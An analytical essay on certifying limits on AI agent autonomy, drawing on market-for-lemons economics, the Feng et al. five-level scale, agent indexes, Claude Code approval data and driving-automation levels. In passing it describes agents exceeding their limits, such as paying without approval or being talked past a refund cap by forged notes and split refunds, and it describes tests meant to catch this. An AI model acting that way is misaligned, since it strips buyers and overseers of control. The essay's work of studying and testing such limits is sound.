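# Can verified limits on AI autonomy be sold as the basis of trust?

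## What is being sold, and why a buyer cannot see it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, rather than only to answer questions. A company that uses one gives up some control over what happens in its name. Some vendors, certifiers, insurers and legislators think this can be made acceptable if somebody checks that the agent acts only within set limits and that its user can stop it, and buyers can then rely on that check. Whether a checked limit can work as a product depends on exactly what the vendor promises and how much of it a buyer can find out.

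Suppose an online shop buys an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The vendor says that the agent can refund up to $100 on its own, that it must ask a member of staff before refunding more, and that the shop can switch it off at once. These are three separate claims, and proof of one is weak evidence for the others.

The first claim is that the limit exists, which is easy to check. Someone can read the agent's settings, ask it for a $101 refund and see whether a staff member receives a request for approval.

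The second is that the limit holds under pressure, which is much harder to show. Customers lie and plead, and some will paste in a forged note from head office or ask for three $90 refunds on the same order. A polite demonstration doesn't test any of this, so the evidence has to come from people who try hard to break the limit and report how often they succeed. A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has made 10,000 refunds without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence, and even that figure assumes that next year's customers will behave like last year's, which they won't once a trick is circulating online.

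Another claim is that the shop can withdraw the agent's powers in time. A promise to do this "at once" should specify a time limit, because an agent that makes 20 refunds a minute, each of up to $100, can pay out $10,000 during a five-minute shutdown. The right evidence is a timed drill in a busy hour, with refunds already in the queue, run by whoever is on shift. The drill should also show that the stop works without the agent's cooperation.

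### Autonomy, certificates and scope

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. It differs from capability, because a developer can make a very capable model wait for the user's approval or let a poor one run unattended all night. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision and grades it on a five-level scale according to the user's role.

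Autonomy is bounded when it is confined to stated actions, tools, amounts, places or times. It is revocable when the user, or another authorised party, can withdraw it while the agent is running, with effect within a stated time. An agent can have more autonomy for some actions than for others. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from how independently the action goes ahead. Its scale has one level for acting only after human approval and a higher one for acting alone inside a "bounded authority envelope". The shop's agent is at the higher level for an $80 refund and at the lower one for a $140 refund.

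ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines certification as a third party's statement that something has met specified requirements. The third party is the certifier, and the document it issues is the certificate. A vendor's statement about its own product is a "declaration", even if a consultant under the vendor's control makes it. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the certifier, and it is generally optional. ISO, which writes standards but does not certify anyone, advises customers to look for accreditation but adds that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

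A buyer can most easily go wrong on a certificate's scope, which is the exact agent, model version, tools and setting that it covers. Suppose a certifier tested the refund agent in March, on one model, with access to the refund system only. By June the vendor has moved to a newer model and added a tool for issuing gift vouchers. The March certificate may still be on the vendor's website, but it does not cover vouchers. ISO/IEC terms for keeping a certificate current include surveillance (repeating the checks), suspension and withdrawal. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity is not, of itself, a contractual or legal guarantee, so if the certified agent refunds $4,000 to a fraudster, the certificate alone does not entitle the shop to compensation.

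### Where the limit sits

There are two quite different ways to build the $100 limit, and the same sentence on a sales page describes both.

In one, the limit sits in ordinary software outside the model. The model cannot move money itself. It can only send a request, such as "refund order 5512, $140", to a separate program, which compares the amount with the cap and either passes the request to the payment system or holds it for a person. The program applies the cap even if a customer has fooled the model. Permissions work the same way, so an agent without the password to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary. A certifier can read such a program line by line and test its edge cases.

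In the other, the vendor instructs the model not to refund more than $100 without approval. The payment system would accept a larger refund, so the limit holds only as long as the model complies. It usually will, but that is a statistical result about one model under one set of tests, and the vendor can invalidate it overnight by switching models.

Outside enforcement is the better thing to buy where it is available, but it has gaps. A $100 cap on each refund does not prevent three refunds of $90 on the same order unless the program also adds up refunds per order, and a cap on refunds does not limit vouchers. Simple software also cannot enforce some limits. "Never refund more than $100" is easy to code, but "Never promise a customer something the shop cannot deliver" requires a judgment about meaning, so the buyer again depends on a model, either the agent's own or a second one that watches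 it. Most real agents will have some limits that simple software enforces and others that depend on a model, so a certificate that does not separate the two leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

### Lemons, and tuna

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that the market could solve this without certificates, with careful vendors charging more and careless ones going out of business. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates it with second-hand cars, a "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. In its model, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, the owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody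 pays 1. At a price of 0.75, more owners withdraw their cars, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers value that at about 0.56. At every price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no car sells.

The argument about cars also applies to agents. One vendor builds the outside program, pays people to attack it and rehearses the shutdown. Another writes an instruction to the model and copies the first vendor's sales page. If the shop cannot tell them apart, both get the same price, and the first vendor earns no return on its extra spending. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) makes this argument about agents that hire other agents through public directories, where a listing shows a skill as present or absent and a reliable provider's entry looks the same as an overclaimer's. The paper is theoretical and reports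 no new measurements.

Real buyers may not leave the market as buyers in Akerlof's model do. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people chose repeatedly between deciding for themselves and delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, participants delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. The market was simulated, and the hidden quality was accuracy rather than limits on autonomy. Still, the result suggests that a lemons market in AI agents might have brisk trade in bad products, which is harder to notice than a collapse.

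Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem: guarantees, which put the risk on the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by not coming back; and licensing. Customers can only retaliate if they find out that they got a bad product. A car's owner soon learns whether it is a lemon, but buyers of some goods can't judge the quality even long after the sale. Darby and Karni (1973) called these credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the subject, begins with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in your trunk. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the term covers two situations. In one, a car owner doesn't know which repair she needs, though she can tell afterwards whether the car runs. In the other, a shopper knows she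 wants dolphin-friendly tuna but can't tell, even after eating it, whether she got it.

A buyer usually cannot tell whether a verified limit works, even after using it. Suppose a shop wants to cap its AI model's refunds at $100. If every refund for a year comes in under $100, the shop still cannot tell whether a program enforced the cap or no one had yet pushed the model hard enough to exceed it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the general problem that a party delegating to an agent knows less than it needs to before choosing the agent, and may still know too little after the agent has acted. A bad limit can go unnoticed for a long time and then cause a large loss in a single afternoon.

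Dulleck and colleagues also tested remedies, in an experiment with 936 participants acting as sellers and customers. Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would make the market efficient. Under liability, sellers had to supply something good enough to solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, customers could see what they had received, and sellers had to charge accordingly. Liability made a large difference, while verifiability made little or none. Competition cut prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little. The goods in the experiment resembled car repairs more than tuna, and the liability rule made undersupply impossible, which no warranty or lawsuit fully does. Even so, the result suggests that better information may not fix the market by itself.

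### When a certificate carries information

A certificate is a signal, and Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when a signal is informative. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, with or without schooling. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the schooling, so he does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does better to get it. Schooling therefore separates the two groups, as it would at any threshold between 1 and 2. If it cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers could not use schooling to tell them apart.

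For a certified limit to distinguish honest vendors from pretenders, the certificate must cost an honest vendor less than the extra revenue it brings, and cost a pretender more than that revenue. The pretender's cost includes the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Mittal reaches the same condition for agent directories, where honest and false claims separate once keeping up an exaggerated claim costs more than it gains.

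An example with invented numbers shows how much a certificate's reliability depends on the test's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 vendors claim the $100 limit, 300 of them truly have it, and all apply for a certificate. If the test passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, it certifies 285 vendors that have the limit and 140 that don't. A buyer who picks a certified vendor at random then has about a 67% chance of getting one with the limit, up from 30% without certification. If the test passed only 5% of false claims, it would certify 35 vendors without the limit, and the buyer's chance would rise to about 89%.

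Pretenders apply when they expect to gain more than the application costs. Suppose a certificate is worth $50,000 in extra sales and applying costs $8,000. A pretender with a 20% chance of passing expects to gain $10,000, so it applies. With a 5% chance it expects only $2,500 and doesn't apply, so nearly every certificate is genuine. Penalties can also deter pretenders under the weaker test, where the chance of passing is 20%. Applying stops being profitable once a falsely certified vendor expects to lose $10,000 on average from detection, which means a penalty of $100,000 if one in ten is caught.

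Retakes, by contrast, make a certificate less reliable. If a vendor that fails can quietly try again, with up to three independent attempts in all, a 20% false-pass rate rises to 49% and the share of honest vendors among the certified drops to about 47%. This is one reason to worry when vendors choose and pay their own certifiers.

Even a truthful certificate can fail commercially. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two competing AI firms in a market where only some users understand certification, but all users notice that the better product is slower. If reliability is worth $10 to each user, the delay costs each $3, and a fifth of users understand the certificate, the better product looks on average $1 worse than its rival ($2 − $3). In part of the model, both firms then sell the low-quality version, although customers and firms together would gain if one firm sold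 the better one. The model fits agents with limits well, since customers notice the delay when an agent waits for a person's approval. Liability, in the model, makes low quality more expensive for the firm whether or not users understand certification.

A certificate can also become outdated. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, treats independent evaluation as a precondition for certifying AI and holds that the duty to back up claims should continue throughout a system's life. With agents, the obvious danger is that a vendor swaps the model without changing the product page. A certificate can also become outdated when the product stays the same. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, gives the example of an internet camera that met every requirement but becomes exploitable because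 attackers now have AI agents. On this argument, a certificate that no longer tracks quality is worse than none, because it moves risk onto the buyers least able to see it.

Someone also has to check the certifiers. Mittal proposes that they publish tests anyone can rerun, and post a bond that harmed customers can claim if a rerun exposes inflated results. Mittal concedes that this fails for qualities that are expensive to reproduce. A month of skilled attacks on a live agent is much harder to rerun than a $101 refund request.

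The same questions therefore apply to a refund cap, a privacy seal or the label on a self-driving feature. What does the seller promise, for which version of the product, and within how many seconds? Who checks the promise, how do they check it, and who pays them? What happens to the certificate when the product or its environment changes? Who bears the loss when the limit fails?

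## Autonomy certificates for AI agents: the 2025 proposal

Feng and colleagues proposed certificates based on their five-level scale of autonomy. A third party would check how independently an agent acts, then certify the highest level at which it may operate. This is about as pure a version of a verified limit as anyone has proposed, since the certificate would cover only autonomy. It remains a proposal, and the test outlined with it measures something other than that limit.

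### One task at five levels

The scale looks like the numbered levels that engineers use for driving automation, but each level is named after the user's role. To isolate autonomy, Feng and colleagues change only the division of labour between user and agent from one level to the next. The agent always has the same model and the same tools, which let it operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

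| Level and user's role | What happens with the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. |
| L2, collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and both write in a shared document. | The user can change the agent's work and take over any part of it at any time. |
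| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does the research. It asks which literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. | The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| L4, approver | The agent displays its plan without inviting comments and picks its own datasets. It turns to the user for a password or to confirm the report's format. | The user chooses beforehand which actions need approval, and grants or refuses it. |
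| L5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report with analysis and charts. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The refund agent from the previous section would sit at L4.

A level on this scale does not measure how much the agent can do or how quickly the user can stop it, and the shop would want to know both. Feng and colleagues treat the first as a separate property called agency. An L3 agent with access to the payroll can do far more harm than an agent that runs unattended all night with only a calculator. At L5 the off-switch is the only control the user has left, but the proposal lists its design as an open question and does not specify how quickly it must work.

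### What the certificate would cover

The certificate would be a digital document recording an agent's maximum autonomy level, valid for one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. The developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and even other agents could read it. That matters when agents work in teams, because a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, and a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it.

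To get a certificate, a developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. It is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer lists what must be true for a system to be safe, argues with evidence that each item is true, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. In an L4 case for the refund agent, the developer might claim that no refund above $100 goes out without a staff member's approval. The developer would explain that a separate program controls the money, and include that program's code and the results of attempts to get round it.

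The certifier would then run private tests. If the agent passes, the developer gets a certificate for the level argued for in the case. If it fails, the certifier asks the developer to revise the agent, the case or both. Private tests are sensible because a developer can't tune an agent to questions the developer hasn't seen. But the proposal doesn't limit retakes, which make a certificate less reliable. A certifier could reduce the problem by writing new tests for each attempt and publishing how many attempts an agent needed.

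Any change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that can edit a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would have to repeat the procedure, though it would be faster for a small change. This strict rule is a good one because it would have required the refund agent to be recertified when it acquired a voucher tool after its test.

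The commercial terms are much vaguer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. They don't settle who would pay the certifier, or what would happen to a developer whose agent turned out to exceed its level. Both questions affect whether a developer with a weak limit would bother to apply.

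### The assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues reject ordinary benchmarks for determining an agent's level of autonomy, because these measure capability instead. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent has a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI.

1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass mark T. Run the agent with no help from the user. If it reaches T, grade it L5.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who does what an L4 user does, such as approving and refusing actions.
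3. If it still falls short, increase the user's involvement round by round, from consultant to collaborator to operator, until the agent reaches T.
4. Read the log of what the user did in the successful round, and assign the matching level.

Grading an agent L1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, a tester can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

Suppose a developer builds an agent to restock an office and makes it ask before every purchase. Each test task has ten steps, such as counting the printer paper, comparing suppliers and filling the basket, with payment as the tenth. T is 80%. In the first round, with nobody there to answer, the agent completes nine steps, asks for permission to pay and stops. Its score of 90% is above T, so the procedure grades it L5, the level of an agent that never asks, even though it bought nothing without permission.

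The procedure can also understate an agent's autonomy. Suppose a second agent pays without asking but keeps ordering the wrong paper. It scores 40% alone and reaches 80% only when a user plans every step for it, so the procedure grades it L1. A cautious buyer going by the grades would choose this agent over the first, even though only this one spends money without permission.

The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to pass, but the certificate is meant to guarantee a limit on what the agent will do without its user. The two differ whenever an agent could do more than its developer lets it do, which is the situation the certificate is for. The grade also depends on the pass mark. With T at 95%, the first agent fails alone but passes once a user approves the payment, so it is graded L4 although nobody has changed it.

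Feng and colleagues first write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but then design one to find the "minimum level of user involvement needed". Only the requested involvement is a fact about how the developer built the agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, Lassiter and Bent (2026) report that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and they present the view of Feng and colleagues as a correction. But the test Feng and colleagues designed has a pass mark for task success, so it is itself a capability benchmark with a helper added. However, they call these early ideas, and the certificate does not depend on this particular test.

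A test of the ceiling would begin with a list of actions that the agent must not take alone. The tester would then give the agent every opportunity and reason to take them. For example, the user doesn't reply for an hour, a discount ends in five minutes, and the supplier claims by email that the manager has already approved the order. The tester would check what reached the payment system, rather than rely on the agent's own account, and count the payments made without genuine prior approval. Whether the agent finished its task wouldn't affect the score. The grade would be the highest level of autonomy the agent showed in any run, so a single unapproved payment would be enough to refuse an L4 certificate.

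Passing such a test wouldn't prove that an agent never exceeds its ceiling, for the same reason that a clean record of refunds doesn't. The test also depends on the list of actions that need approval. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to determine which actions are consequential enough to be on it, and a certifier would face the same difficulty. Testing is harder at lower levels of autonomy. A tester can see whether a payment was approved, but whether an L3 agent consulted its user *enough* about the direction of some research is a matter of opinion. The most trustworthy certificates would be those for L4 agents with a short list of named actions.

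### Reading the code instead

If a limit is part of an agent's design, a certifier could look for it there. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) without running any agents. Three researchers read the code of ten applications written with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. They graded each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents pass work to one another, whether a human is in the loop, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

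Some of these grades depend on a single setting, such as AutoGen's parameter for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement. Eight got the highest grade for actions, which means they can run arbitrary code.

Code inspection comes closer than the assisted evaluation to establishing an upper limit on an agent's autonomy, because a setting that blocks the agent until a person answers limits it however good the model is. But settings can be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, and an application can combine one sub-agent that consults the user with several that never do. Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs.

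The graders' agreement is the other weak point. Cihon and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was a respectable 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement. For actions it was only 0.30, because developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, which makes it hard to trace what an application can do. It would be hard to base a certificate that limits an agent's actions on a grade that three careful readers of the same code so often dispute, though ten applications are too few to show how much agreement would improve with better instructions.

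### The operational envelope

Another approach is to write the limit down formally before testing it. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's "operational envelope" as the actions it may take (Π), the subject areas it may reason about (Σ), the safety properties that must always hold (Φ), the regulations that bind it (Γ) and its autonomy level (Λ). One of their examples is an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial firm. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report and escalate to a person, but it may not approve a loan or make a trade. It must never reveal to a customer that it has reported them as suspicious.

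Take a record of the agent's work in which sᵢ is the situation at step i and aᵢ is the action it took. The record complies with the envelope if, at every step,

aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, φ(sᵢ) holds for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds for every γ in Γ.

An agent complies only if every action is on the permitted list, every situation falls within the permitted subjects, and no step violates a safety property or a regulation. This defines a ceiling on its autonomy, and software could check it line by line, given a complete log and rules precise enough to compute.

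The condition omits the autonomy level Λ, even though Λ is part of the envelope. An agent that should only make suggestions could therefore file a report without approval and still comply, as long as filing reports is on the permitted list and no separate rule requires approval. The condition also applies to one step at a time, so it would catch a customer getting three $90 refunds on the same order only if the description of the situation includes a running total.

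Λ also has its own scale, from L0 to L3. At L2, an agent acts alone within its bounds and escalates when it is unsure. At L2 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, the agent and user share the work. Lassiter and Bent compare several such scales, including one from a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "consultant", with the AI as the consultant. A certificate that read only "L2" could therefore mean three different things.

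Tuan and Sanyal would attach a digital signature that binds each certificate to one version of the code, the model and the underlying rules, so that software could detect an outdated certificate. Their approval rule is looser than their definition, though. An agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, and a person reviews it if it passes between 80% and 95%. An agent could therefore fail one scenario in twenty, including the one in which it tips off a suspect, and still be approved. To certify a hard limit, a certifier would need some scenarios that the agent must pass.

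The pilot study tested only the writing of the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating them with a language model, producing 1,800 scenarios across four regulated industries in the United States and Vietnam. Their own method uses an ontology, which is a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. Its scenarios covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, the highest of the four. A method that crosses invented personas with types of situation covered 33.1%. Giving a model only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, and the ontology method's lead over this wasn't statistically significant. The framework requires 95% coverage before a certificate counts as complete. The software gate that would keep a rejected agent out of use is still a design.

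### Thirty products on the scale

Staufer, Feng and colleagues applied the five levels to real products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The Index appeared in February 2026 and describes 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven specialists filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, websites, demos and other public material, but did not test the agents' behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

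Chat assistants mostly scored L1 to L3. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, mostly scored L4 or L5, and some gave the user little chance to step in before they finished. On business platforms, the AI helps at L1 or L2 while a customer designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email, with nobody watching.

Many products also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary use of Perplexity, an AI search product, at L2 and its "deep research" mode at L5. A certificate with one maximum level for the whole product would have to list L5, which doesn't describe ordinary use. Certifiers would have to certify each mode separately, and buyers would have to know which mode they were using.

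The levels in the Index are based on what vendors have published, so they are closer to the vendors' own declarations than to certified facts. Little other evidence was available. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Some vendors may test and keep the results private, but buyers can't rely on tests they don't know about. Outsiders couldn't learn much by inspecting code either, since 23 of the products are fully closed.

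Stop controls were better documented. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found none for four others, although these run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Feng and colleagues treat an emergency off-switch as a required control even at L5, so a certifier applying their scale would first have to ask these four vendors whether their agents have one.

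### Approvals that nobody reads

An L4 limit restrains an agent only if the user thinks before approving. Feng and colleagues raise "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question, and 2026 usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was fairly discouraging on this point. At the start of that year, Claude Code requested approval for each action by default, though users could turn this off.

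Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported in February that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible, but an interruption only helps if it comes before the damage.

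Users who left the prompts on approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

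Anthropic published the August figures to justify a change to its product, and the testers may have been careless because the code wasn't theirs. But even if people are three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

The change replaced most of the prompts with a classifier that automatically reviews each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Willison pointed out that 11% still got through, though he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour.

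Autonomy levels may be a poor guide to safety. Taking the user out of most approvals moves Claude Code from L4 towards L5, yet in the experiment the classifier stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the people did. A buyer who assumed that a lower level meant a safer agent would have chosen the worse protection. Feng and colleagues never claim that the levels rank agents by safety, but buyers may read a number on a certificate that way.

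Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. If so, a certificate should record how often an agent asks for approval and about what, because an agent that asks constantly may get less real supervision than one that asks only occasionally.

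A certificate's scope is also a problem, because users can change Claude Code's permission mode with a keyboard shortcut. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. An L4 certificate would have been worthless for those sessions, even though the vendor had done nothing to invalidate it. On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Feng and colleagues' renewal rule would have required a new certificate to replace one issued for the July default.

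### The nearest thing to an issued certificate

As of December 2026, no third party is known to have issued an autonomy certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues described, which states an agent's maximum level of autonomy. AIUC-1, which combines certification of AI agents with insurance, is a separate scheme. A draft by Sharif (2026), *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes putting an agent's capabilities, its "trust level" and limits on what it may delegate into the type of digital certificate that websites already use. A certifier could record an autonomy limit there, but the draft doesn't define autonomy levels or a test for them.

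The closest match to the proposal is a sample certificate from the consulting firm Accenture, which runs a gallery of AI agents. Accenture's *Agent Maturity* displays the certificate, which rates an investment research agent "L3 — User as Consultant" and has a certificate number and an expiry date. Accenture credits the paper by Feng and colleagues as one of its inspirations and labels the certificate as in development. The issue date, in January 2025, is earlier than the paper, so the date is probably a placeholder.

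Accenture's scheme also differs from the proposal in almost every respect that matters to a buyer. The firm grades agents in its own gallery, so there is no third party. A language model assigns the level by answering a questionnaire from the agent's metadata, and the questions for L3 are mainly about whether several agents work together. Accenture's *Certifying Agents* describes substantial evidence behind each certificate, with a snapshot of the code and reports from performance and security tests, but that evidence concerns how ready the agent is for use. Accenture also treats the level as an achievement rather than an upper limit on autonomy. It calls L5 the highest "maturity", so a developer in the gallery has a reason to want a high number, and an agent that stops to ask its user looks less mature.

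## Driving automation: levels that were certified and levels that were advertised

Cars are the longest-running market in which the level of autonomy is a selling point. Mercedes-Benz sold a system with narrow limits that a government authority had checked, while Tesla sold one under names that a California judge found misleading. Mercedes has since withdrawn its system, and Tesla's keeps gaining customers. But the two companies were selling quite different things, so this outcome is weaker evidence against verified limits than it seems.

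### Levels that the maker assigns

The usual scale for driving automation comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may warn or brake in an emergency, but does no sustained driving. | Drive. |
| 1 | It steers or controls the speed, but not both. | Do the rest of the driving. |
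| 2 | It steers and controls the speed. | Watch the road constantly and step in whenever necessary. |
| 3 | It does all the driving in certain conditions, and asks the person to take over when it can't continue. | Take over when asked. Until then, the person may look away. |
| 4 | It does all the driving in certain conditions, and can bring the car to safety without help. | Nothing, within those conditions. |
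| 5 | It does all the driving wherever a human driver could. | Nothing. |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3, because at level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. A level 3 system may still be less capable than a level 2 system, able to do little more than follow a lorry through a traffic jam while the level 2 system can handle city junctions.

Every system below level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. The domain matters as much as the scope of a certificate, because "level 4" could describe a taxi that covers a whole city or a shuttle that circles one car park.

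Under SAE's J3016, the level reflects what the maker designed the system to do. SAE does not test cars or certify levels, and nobody has to measure them. In one respect this is sounder than the assisted evaluation of Feng and colleagues, which grades an agent by how much help it needs to succeed. A level 3 car stays at level 3 even if it drives badly, because its maker has told the driver that she may look away.

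But the maker assigns the level to its own product, and it can have good reasons to choose a low one. California requires a special permit for cars at level 3 and above, and at level 2 the driver remains responsible for the driving. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its system would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, as Wccftech reported. That description was accurate, but buyers saw the product's name rather than Tesla's letters to the DMV.

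### Drive Pilot

Mercedes's Drive Pilot was a level 3 system that a government authority checked before it went on sale. UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan apply, sets rules for cars that keep to their lane without a driver watching. When it took effect in January 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic. To get approval, a carmaker must let inspectors examine its safety analysis and let testers put the car through set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. A government authority decides whether to approve the system, though the carmaker pays for the tests.

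In December 2021, Drive Pilot became the first system from any carmaker to meet these requirements, and Mercedes offered it in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The German authority approved this one system's compliance with Regulation 157, though press reports often shorten this to a phrase such as "Level 3-certified", which appears in TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The approval is far more useful to a buyer than a certified level would be, because the regulation specifies what the car must do.

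When Drive Pilot approaches the edge of its domain, for example because a traffic jam is clearing, it signals the driver to take over. Under Regulation 157, the system must keep driving in the meantime, normally for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. If the driver has fallen ill or asleep, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The driver can also take control at any time by steering or braking. A recorder logs when the system was on and when it issued a takeover request, which helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash. The refund agent's buyer would want some version of each of these features.

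German law lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while such a system is driving, but they must stay ready to take over. If the car injures somebody, its registered keeper is liable without proof of fault, so the keeper's insurer normally pays first. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer if the system was defective. Mercedes told American journalists in 2022 that it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while engaged. Few sellers of automation have made such a statement, though it is weaker than a term in a contract.

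### Why Mercedes withdrew it

The approved conditions were narrow. In the United States, according to ArenaEV, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, below 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather, and in heavy traffic with a car in front to follow. Regulators later raised the maximum speed in Regulation 157 to 130 km/h, but Mercedes raised its German limit only to 95 km/h.

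Buyers paid a lot for level 3 automation. S&P Global (2026) puts the price of the option in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000, and Mercedes's American subscription started at $2,500 a year. Suppose an American commuter drives 300 hours a year, 20 of them in a suitable traffic jam, in daylight and on an approved road. At the subscription price, she pays $125 for each hour in which she may look away from the road. These figures for her driving are hypothetical, but she would need many more hours in such traffic to make the price attractive.

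In January 2026, Mercedes decided to leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. The revised EQS, its large electric car, also came without it. The company cited middling demand and high production costs. The system relied on expensive laser sensors (lidar), and ArenaEV reports that one of the main suppliers, Luminar, had struggled to meet its contract. In November, Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the company had moved too early.

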